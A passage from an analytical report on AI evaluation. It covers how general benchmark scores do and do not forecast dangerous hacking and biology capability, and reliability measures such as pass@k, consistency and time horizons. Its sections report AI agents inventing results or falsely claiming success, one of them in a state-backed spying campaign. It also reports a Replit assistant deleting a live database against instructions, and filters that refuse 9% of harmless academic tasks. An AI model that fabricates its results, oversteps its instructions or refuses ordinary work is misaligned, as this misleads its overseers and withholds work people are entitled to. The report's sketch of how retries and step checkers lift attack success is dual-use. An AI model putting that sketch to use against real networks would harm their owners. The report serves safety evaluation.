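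A virology score predicts performance in distant fields no better than any other sign of general capability. When Jackson and colleagues compared models by field, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and the sciences. A law firm that chose its model by a science ranking could easily pick the wrong one. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in the sciences but sixteenth overall.

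### What a few dozen related models can't show

All these studies treat each model as one observation, and there are not many models. For example, the correlation between capability and scores on the ambiguous bias questions is −0.37 across 26 models. If those models were independent, a standard 95% interval would run from about −0.66 to +0.02, so the real relationship could be fairly strong or absent. Under the same assumption, the interval for hazardous biology knowledge would be +0.74 to +0.94, which leaves little doubt that it rises with capability.

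However, the 26 models are not independent. Eight are sizes of Qwen 1.5, and five more are versions of Llama. Models from one family share training data and methods, and therefore many of the same strengths and faults. Another size of Qwen adds less information than a model from a new company, so the true intervals are wider than the standard formula gives. Resampling whole companies, as Wang and colleagues did, gives better estimates of the intervals, but they are still rough with only eight or nine companies.

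Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. Among Wang and colleagues' first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

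Correlations can also change when new models are added. Among the original 21 models with the necessary results, those with more general knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. After Wang and colleagues added 19 more models, the correlation was −0.16. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the relationship weakened, but the earlier figure is unreliable. The 2024 result that more capable models were more sycophantic may also no longer hold, because developers can train against a fault once they know about it.

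The range of models matters too. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks covering many years tend to agree, because almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. People who choose between products usually compare recent models of similar ability. A standard formula gives the effect of a narrower range:

r′ = ru / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

Here r is the correlation across the full range, and u is the spread of capability in the narrower group as a fraction of the full spread. If u is one third, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability falls from 0.81 to about 0.42, and the correlation for hazardous biology knowledge falls from 0.875 to about 0.52. The expected correlation between the two tests then drops from 0.71 to about 0.22. So general capability can explain why this year's models beat those from three years ago on both tests, but help little in predicting which of two leading models is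 more truthful.

Adjusting for capability with MMLU and GPQA scores can be incomplete, because these benchmarks test knowledge and, as Wang and colleagues note, don't cover planning or tool use. Two agent tests that both depend on planning may still correlate after the adjustment, and what looks like incremental information may only be a part of general capability that the benchmarks don't measure.

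Finally, comparing finished models can't show what would happen if a developer changed one thing, because two companies' models differ in data, size, training methods and safety work all at once. To find out whether extra virology training improves medical advice, or whether making a model less sycophantic changes how it responds to dangerous requests, researchers have to train versions that differ only in that respect and run both dangerous-capability evaluations and everyday reliability tests on them.

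## Ordinary skill scores as early warning of dangerous capability

Newer models generally beat older ones on both everyday tests and dangerous-capability evaluations. If progress is steady enough, a developer might use ordinary benchmark scores to predict when a future model will be able to do something dangerous, and have safeguards ready in time. The developer would need to know how fast models are improving and how hard the dangerous task is compared with the tests that today's models take.

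### One scale for models and tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI now calculates it from 41 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of these, but the index can still compare models because their sets of benchmarks overlap. For example, a model with scores on both a mathematics test and a coding test links the models that have only a mathematics score to those that have only a coding score.

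Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind the index:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

This formula applies the S-shaped curve for a single question to a whole benchmark, where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. On a steep benchmark, models go from failing almost everything to passing almost everything within a few points of capability.

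A program adjusts all these values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A value means little until we convert it back into a test score. For example, GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting has a value of about 142, and Epoch AI lists its scores as 78% on a mock mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

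Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71% of the variation on average. Some of the prediction errors broadly fit the "Claudiness" pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images.

The researchers also used the capability values to predict the length of software task each model could complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation, while individual benchmarks typically explained about 62%. The ability to work alone for long periods matters in several threat models, but these tasks tested software skill, not hacking or biology. For biology, the strong correlation between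 general capability and hazardous knowledge in the 2024 data suggests that an index could predict quiz scores. It doesn't show that anyone could predict when a model will be able to help a novice in a laboratory.

### From an index value to a date

Suppose today's best model has an index value of 165, and the dangerous task is a set of simulated break-ins with a midpoint of 175. The index rises by 15 points a year. The best model should reach the midpoint in

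(175 − 165) / 15 × 12 = 8 months

With an invented slope of 0.2, the formula gives these expected scores:

| Months from now | Best model's index value | Expected score on the break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 12% |
| 4 | 170 | 27% |
| 8 | 175 | 50% |
| 12 | 180 | 73% |

If the midpoint estimate is wrong by 5 points, the date moves by 4 months. The crossing could be 4 months away or 12.

Errors of this size are quite possible. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a value of 161.7, with a 90% interval from about 159 to 165, so the uncertainty about the model alone amounts to two or three months. A test's difficulty is harder to estimate, especially when the test is new and nearly every model fails it. At the bottom of the curve, models of very different ability all score close to zero, so it is hard to locate the midpoint from their scores. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates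 the difficulty of such tests. That would make a forecast too late, which is more dangerous than making it too early.

The 50% threshold is also arbitrary. An attacker who can keep trying might be satisfied with a 20% success rate. In the example, the best model would reach 20% at an index value of about 168, two and a half months away.

The rate of progress can change too. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A developer who expected a gain in the score to take 15 months at the old rate would have had only about 8.

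### Hacking in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses each model's success rates to estimate the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

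In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February. Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, so the revision cut the expected wait from 24 months to about 14. The new models Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, then substantially exceeded both trends.

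| Measure | Trend before April 2026 | Results in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, length of hacking task | Doubling every 8 months, revised to 4.7 | Both models well above either trend |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | Steady rise since early 2025 | Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead, GPT-5.5 about 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Up 14 points a year since September 2024 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro close to the trend |

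AISI can't say precisely how far ahead the two models were because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A few harder tasks could have lowered its result considerably. AISI also doesn't know whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. The February estimate was a poor guide to what happened in April, even though it didn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any single earlier model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

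The general index showed little sign of a jump. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would give about 160 in late April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. That model scored 158.7, and its Pro version scored 161.7.

However, this comparison is more informative about GPT-5.5 than about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that an early version of Mythos Preview has a hacking score but no general one, so the index can't show whether that version's general capability jumped too. The general index also contains almost no hacking benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add its own collection of them to build the separate hacking index.

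Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview's lead over the hacking trend, and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5's. Some people had argued that the two models were about equally good, partly because some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models were close to the top of the older tests, which left little room for a difference to show.

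The size of the jump also depends on which part of hacking a test measures. The benchmarks in the hacking index mostly test exploit development, or turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding weaknesses. Companies reported far more weaknesses after its release, but they were also spending far more to look for them. Earlier models may have been able to find many of the same ones.

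### Whether coding tests gave useful notice

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is a developer's explanation of its own model, not the result of a controlled experiment. If it is right, coding tests measure one of the causes of hacking skill and should give some warning of it.

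Ordinary skill scores gave reason to expect better hacking, but they didn't show when it would arrive. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a general index value of 155, about one point below the leading model then. Yet it hardly ever built a working exploit without help. When Anthropic had it try to turn weaknesses in the Firefox browser into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

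The formula helps explain why forecasting would have been difficult. Suppose success on a test rises from 1% to 70%. With a slope of 0.2, that rise takes about 27 points of capability, or 22 months at 15 points a year. With a slope of 0.6, it takes 9 points, or about 7 months. While every model scores close to zero, nobody can tell which slope is right.

Success at attacks with many steps could rise especially steeply as ordinary skill improves. If a model completes each step of a ten-step attack 60% of the time, it will complete the whole attack about 0.6% of the time. If its success rate on each step rises to 95%, it will complete the whole attack about 60% of the time. (This assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can't recover from a failure.) A steady improvement in ordinary coding could therefore look like a sudden jump in hacking. The results for Mythos Preview fit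 this explanation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short hacking challenges but significant improvement on attacks with several steps. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability both to turn weaknesses into the parts of an attack and to combine those parts.

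Tests that more closely resembled the threat gave better warning. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them. The model could already do an early step in the attack, so exploitation was the obvious next step to watch. Anthropic also runs a test that grades crashes in open-source software from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused well over a hundred crashes at tier 1, about a hundred at tier 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten programs. A graded test can show progress that a pass-or-fail test would record as zero, but this one didn't show how soon a model would reach tier 5.

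Coding scores therefore justified testing each new model for hacking, although they did not reliably predict which model would be able to hack.

Hacking results can also indicate how well a model does ordinary work, at least in software security. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting weaknesses also made it better at patching them. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. This is useful evidence for a company that wants help sorting bugs, but results vary between projects. According to Epoch AI, the model found one minor weakness in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

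### Deciding when to run the full tests

Full dangerous-capability evaluations require time and scarce experts, so developers can use tests that need less of both to decide when to run them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, describes how companies specify the level of hacking skill at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both.

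*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that tests for dangerous capability in two stages. For biology, the developer first runs public benchmarks such as LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, and the biology part of WMDP. The in-depth stage compares the model with experts on questions about biological weapons. A more ambitious version might have people carry out safe laboratory experiments with and without the model. For hacking, the first stage uses public benchmarks such as Cybench. Most of these first-stage tests measure dangerous knowledge or skill directly. LAB-Bench is the closest to an everyday test, and the quoted passage doesn't include a general capability score.

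Anthropic has used a general score in its safety evaluations. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the method, says that Anthropic used its own version of the index when it assessed Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, adds that this version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't comparable with the public ones, so outsiders can't use the public index to check them. The summary describes the index as a way to track progress over time, which is a looser use than setting a fixed score that triggers further tests.

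A fixed trigger needs a margin for error. Suppose full testing and safeguard work take two months, and the developer also wants to allow for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's seven months. It should start both nine months before the predicted crossing, or about 11 points below the midpoint at 15 points a year. In the invented forecast, the best model is only 10 points below, so the full tests are already due.

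Triggers also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview scores close to the maximum on Cybench, so a low pass mark on that benchmark would now probably lead to full testing of every leading model. This is safe but saves no effort, and evaluators can no longer use the score to tell which of those models is the most dangerous.

How early to start depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If p is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, L is the loss from releasing it without the right safeguards, and c is the cost of testing, then testing is worthwhile when

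p × L > c

If testing costs $2 million and the loss would be $500 million, a 0.4% chance of that loss is enough to justify the tests, assuming they would find the capability and safeguards would then prevent the loss. Holding back the model might cost $100 million, which would require a 20% chance to justify. A general capability score may be good enough for deciding whether to test, but deciding to hold back a model requires much more direct evidence.

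Anthropic's own tests revealed Mythos Preview's hacking skill, and the company gave the model first to selected partners so that they could repair important software. At the time of the announcement, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential weaknesses the model had found. A developer who had skipped the hacking tests because the general index was on trend might have given attackers access to a similar model while nearly all of those weaknesses were still open.

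A false alarm wastes testing time and can lead a developer to add precautions that make a product worse. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Precautions can also affect harmless work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 refused or fell back to another model on 9% of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. These precautions may well be justified for a model this capable, but if a developer added them because of a mistaken forecast, users would face the same restrictions for no benefit.

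### Training and tools that break the link

Anyone who forecasts dangerous skills from general scores assumes that the two will keep rising together. If models' skills develop separately, as in the "contingent" world, targeted training on virology or hacking can improve those skills without a matching rise in general scores. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may have low index values even if they are very capable in their own field.

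Training can also cause a false alarm. If a developer optimises a model for popular benchmarks, the index will overestimate its capability. A hacking test can also overestimate capability if the model has already seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software weaknesses, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure to these weaknesses might have affected the results, so it built another version of the test from weaknesses that had become known in the previous three months.

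New tools and larger token budgets can make a model more dangerous without further training (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). To keep its results comparable over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and gives them only simple software. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks in every attempt under this limit, and the sixth in every attempt without it. In longer exercises, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve beyond that. The newest models benefit most from the extra tokens, so forecasts based on the limited tests may become less accurate as models improve.

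Fairly simple software around a model can make a difference. In Anthropic's search for unknown bugs, Mythos Preview first ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Many copies of the model then worked on different files, and a final copy checked the reports. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old bug. An attacker could arrange a model's work in a similar way without changing the model's general index value.

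A model can also change while keeping its name. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. A developer who runs the full tests only when a new model comes out, or only when the general index passes a set value, could miss such an improvement.

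## Best attempt versus typical attempt

Suppose an AI agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time. If the task is breaking into a simulated network, a security tester will be alarmed, because an attacker can keep running the agent until it gets in. If the task is changing airline bookings, the airline will be disappointed, because about seven customers in ten will get the wrong result.

### Two ways to count repeated attempts

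Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts don't affect one another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. For ten attempts, the formulas give these results:

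| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 46% | less than one in a trillion |
| 30% | 97% | about 6 in a million |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

An agent that is right 30% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once if it gets enough tries. But even an agent that is right 90% of the time has only about a one in three chance of serving ten customers without a mistake.

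A test of a model's best attempt gives little information about its typical attempt. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, where one success in 16 trials is enough to pass, a model with a success rate of 4% has an almost even chance of passing, and models with rates of 30% and 90% would both pass nearly every time. A pass therefore doesn't show which of these rates a model has, which would matter a great deal to a company that wanted to use the model to check its own defences.

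A typical success rate (p) on a single task is enough to calculate the best-attempt result (pass@k), but a benchmark score is not, because it is an average over many tasks and very different agents can have the same average. Suppose an erratic agent succeeds 30% of the time on every task, while a steady agent always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the rest. Both score 30%, but after ten attempts at each task, the erratic agent will have solved about 97% of the tasks at least once, and the steady agent will still have solved 30%. An attacker would prefer the erratic agent, while a business would usually prefer the steady one because it can find out which tasks are safe to hand over.

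### Measuring consistency

Testers have to repeat the same tasks to tell such agents apart. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through two sets of everyday tasks, five times each. The first set, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In the second, τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and handles simulated customers' requests for refunds or booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

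An AI agent's reliability can be divided into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much damage results.

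Outcome consistency is the measure that matters most for repeated attempts. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded.

| Successes in five runs | 2p − 1 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | −1 or 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | −0.6 or 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | −0.2 or 0.2 | 0.04 |

An agent that correctly grants a refund in three runs out of five now scores 0.04 for consistency on that task, close to the zero that an even split would get. The February 2026 draft covered 14 models, according to the team's announcement, *New Paper*. Its formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. The team has since corrected the formula, so the draft's consistency figures are out of date. The team's results site, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, describes the change.

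A high consistency score doesn't mean that an agent performs well, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate model (12.9%) has an outcome consistency of 0.84, tied for the highest in the table. On Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that model has a consistency score of 0.761 on τ-bench, with an accuracy of only 20.5%.

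Accuracy and outcome consistency together show how much a second attempt would help. With five runs per task, we can count how many pairs of runs contain at least one success and how many contain two. Averaged over all tasks, this gives

pass@2 = accuracy + (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency)

pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency)

The table applies these formulas to two models with similar accuracy. The figures for GPT-5.2 come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page.

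| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | At least one success in two | Two successes in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 75% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 on τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.795 | 67% | 54% |

GPT-5.5 gains about twice as much from a second attempt as GPT-5.2 does. Outcome consistency therefore helps predict what repeated attempts can achieve, even when accuracy is already known.

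But the calculation holds only for the tasks in the test. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows an overall consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA, where the model answers research questions, and 0.84 on τ-bench, where it changes bookings. If the scores differ that much between these tasks, either one is weak evidence of the model's consistency at hacking.

### What improved and what barely did

The 15 models span about two years of releases, during which accuracy rose steadily. Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than earlier models from the same companies but no more reliable.

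Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke the airline's rules much less often. Most models also coped well when the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run.

Progress on discrimination was also uneven. Discrimination is whether an agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated if it gets 70% of them right, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

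One objection is that separate reliability tests will become unnecessary as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from that point, and that equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. The formula for outcome consistency partly supports both sides. At 60% accuracy, the score can range from 0.04 to nearly 1, but at 95% it can't fall below 0.81. Consistency tests therefore add the least on tasks that models have almost mastered and the most on hard ones, the tasks that dangerous-capability evaluators usually care about.

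The study covers only two benchmarks and uses one software setup for each, and a different setup could produce different results. Another language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so the same models may be less consistent in normal use. Five runs are too few to catch occasional failures reliably. An agent that succeeds at a task 95% of the time will succeed in all five runs 77% of the time.

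A commercial test suggests that a newer model can be less dependable in some kinds of work. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares models on 711 business workflows and counts a run as a success only if the final database is exactly right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about four points lower than GPT-5.5, although it did better on most public tests of agents. The newer models were more likely to find the right information but then took further actions, such as creating duplicate records. Toloka is a vendor and its tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

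### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons also show how much the required success rate matters. Like AISI's estimates for hacking, they measure tasks by how long skilled people take, but METR's tasks are mostly in software. METR fits an S-shaped curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

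The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports both figures for that model. *tdko's Shortform*, by a forum user, lists METR's earlier results for GPT-5 and o3. The remaining figures in the table are METR's 2026 estimates for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | older |
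| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | older |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | older |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | newer |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. A security tester would have seen a big advance, because an attacker can often use a model that fails half the time, but a customer who needed a model to be right four times out of five would hardly have noticed.

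Many customers need a success rate above 80%. If we extend the curve that passes through Opus 4.5's two figures, it reaches 90% at tasks of about seven minutes and 99% at tasks of about seven seconds. Both extrapolations are uncertain, especially the one for 99%, but they show that a model with a horizon of nearly five hours can still be too unreliable on much shorter tasks for someone who can't tolerate mistakes.

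The published figures are uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* suggests that a few odd failures on very short tasks could have lowered the 80% figure. According to the same comment, the model completed only a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. A smooth curve can't represent results like these well.

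Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about seven times that of Opus 4.5, so it is much more dependable on longer tasks. Part of the difference may come from changes to the test tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR still considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is only a lower bound.

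Time horizons are also easy to misread. One of the main researchers behind them explains in a note on their limitations (METR, 2026) that a horizon is the amount of human work a model can replace at the stated success rate, not how long the model can work on its own. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether trying again will help. The model might solve half the tasks of that length every time and never solve the others, in which case an attacker gains nothing from repeated attempts. Or it might solve each task half the time, in which case repeated attempts help a great deal.

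### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI has published results from repeated attempts at a task that closely resembles a real threat. The task is set in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network AISI built, where an attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do this.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The newer version, which AISI tested later, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

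The first complete run showed that Mythos Preview has the capability, but its success rate is much less certain. With only ten attempts per version, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for the first version and about 26% to 88% for the newer one. The rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. A security company selling automated attack tests would need many more runs before it could promise clients a completion rate.

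The simulated network is also unusually favorable to repeated attempts, because it has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alert. In a real network, a failed first attempt might lead the defenders to fix the weakness that the second attempt needed. The formula for pass@k would then overestimate the attacker's chances, because it assumes that each attempt starts afresh.

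### What a retry is worth

If an agent completes each step of such an attack 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing 32 steps is

0.9³² ≈ 3%

Now suppose that the agent or its operator notices every error immediately and can retry the step once. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The chance of completing all 32 steps becomes

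0.99³² ≈ 72.5%

The agent is no better at any individual step, but it is more than 20 times as likely to finish. In practice, people and agents notice only some errors. Let s be the success rate for one try at a step, and let d be the share of errors that someone notices in time to retry. With one retry, the chance of getting through a step is

s + (1 − s) × d × s

With s at 90%, the chance of completing 32 steps depends heavily on d:

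| Share of errors caught in time | Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3% |
| Half | 94.5% | 16% |
| 90% | 98.1% | 54% |
| All | 99% | 72.5% |

To have an even chance of finishing, the agent or its operator must catch about 87% of the errors.

Errors in hacking are often easy to catch. A simple program can check whether an exploit gave access or a stolen password works, without relying on the agent's judgement. An agent that makes many mistakes may therefore still complete a long attack.

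Ordinary office work offers fewer checks of this kind. If an agent refunds the wrong amount, no error message appears, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a customer complains. The agent's own confidence isn't a dependable substitute. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the τ-bench runs the agents were most confident about, most models did no better than on runs picked at random.

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* also found that agents often fail to notice their own mistakes. Models other than OpenAI's GPT series reported finishing the task in 28% to 45% of their failed runs. GPT models did so less often, but only because they rarely reported finishing at all.

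A retry also works only if the error is partly random. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish errors that a retry can correct from persistent blind spots, and Toloka's results contain both. Newer model versions fixed many of the tasks that an agent only sometimes passed, but left unsolved 93% to 99% of the tasks that it always failed. If even one of the 32 steps is a blind spot, the agent will never complete the attack on its own, however many times it tries, though a human operator could do that step for it.

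The calculation changes again if a mistake can't be undone. Suppose every step carries a 2% chance of setting off an alert that ends the attack. The chance of avoiding an alert through all 32 steps is 0.98³², or about 52%. Even an agent that catches half its errors would then succeed less than 38% of the time, since it must both complete the steps and remain unnoticed. Retries also give the defenders more activity to notice. Toloka saw GPT-5.6 continue to act after finding what it needed, a habit that could be a nuisance in an office and a serious weakness in a covert attack.

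### Fabricated results in a real spying campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude in a spying campaign against companies and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets and made the main decisions, while Claude did most of the other work. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made results up. For instance, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Hallucination benchmarks count the same kind of errors, although here these errors hindered the attackers.

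In the calculation above, a fabricated success is an error that the agent doesn't catch. The operators caught some of these errors by checking the work themselves, much as a programmer reviews code from an AI assistant. Some checks, such as trying a password, are quick, but reading a large set of files to see if they contain anything secret takes much longer.

The campaign therefore shows that fabrication can slow an attack without preventing it. Fabrication may also limit how many organisations a group can attack at once. In an invented example, operators spend 60% of their time checking Claude's claims. If a more truthful model halved that time, the same team could handle about 43% more targets. A lower hallucination rate, which benefits ordinary users, would then also be evidence that a campaign could be larger.

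We can't tell from the report how large this effect was. It comes from the company that makes the model, and it gives no rates, only "often" and "sometimes". The attackers also used models from 2025, and models have since become better at both hacking and checking their own work.

### Which threats reliability data can help assess

Everyday reliability data are least informative about attacks in which each attempt takes little money or effort, success is easy to recognise and failure has few consequences for the attacker. A criminal who wants to break into any poorly protected company can try thousands. If an agent succeeds against 2% of them, a thousand attempts produce about 20 victims. A 98% failure rate would make the agent a terrible product but would give the public little protection, so a developer who cited it as reassurance would be confusing the typical attempt with the best one.

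Reliability data are more useful for assessing the risk of an attack on one well-defended organisation. An agent attacking such a target has few chances, and a clumsy action may alert the defenders. Its success therefore depends partly on how often it takes unnecessary actions, misses its own mistakes or mishandles an unexpected fault. Everyday tests can measure these, but they would need tasks closer to hacking than airline bookings are.

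Undetected errors could also matter a great deal in biology. A novice may be unable to recognise bad laboratory advice, and an experiment may take weeks to fail. By then the novice may have used up scarce materials and still not know which step went wrong. The novice would therefore catch a small share of errors and have few chances to retry. A model's accuracy and calibration in ordinary laboratory advice are relevant evidence, but trials in which people do the practical work provide more direct evidence.

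Reliability also matters if the worry is that a model might pursue a long plan without people to correct it. Such a plan could depend on hundreds of steps, so the 80% time horizon or a measure like pass^k would be more informative than the 50% horizon. But this reasoning doesn't apply to harm that takes a single action, and unreliability can cause such harm. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

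Even where unreliability limits a threat, the limit may not last. An attacker who adds a program to check each step could raise the chance of finishing from 3% to more than 70% without using a better model. Everyday tests usually leave out such checks because an ordinary user wouldn't build them. Evaluators who want to use reliability data in a threat assessment should therefore test the agent with the checks a determined attacker could add, and measure how many errors still get through.

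Customers could learn much more from hacking tests if evaluators published the result of every attempt, not only whether the model passed. A security tester can use AISI's count of 3 successes in 10 attempts, together with the average number of steps, to estimate the chance of at least one success, and a customer can use the same figures to estimate how often a run will finish. OpenAI and other developers already have these counts from their own tests, so publishing them would require no extra runs.

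## Trials with people in medicine, software, biology and persuasion

A model can attack a simulated network alone, but in many threat models, and in most everyday use, the result depends on what a person does with the model's answer. A novice in a laboratory, like a patient with a bad headache, has to ask a useful question, recognise a good answer and then act on it.

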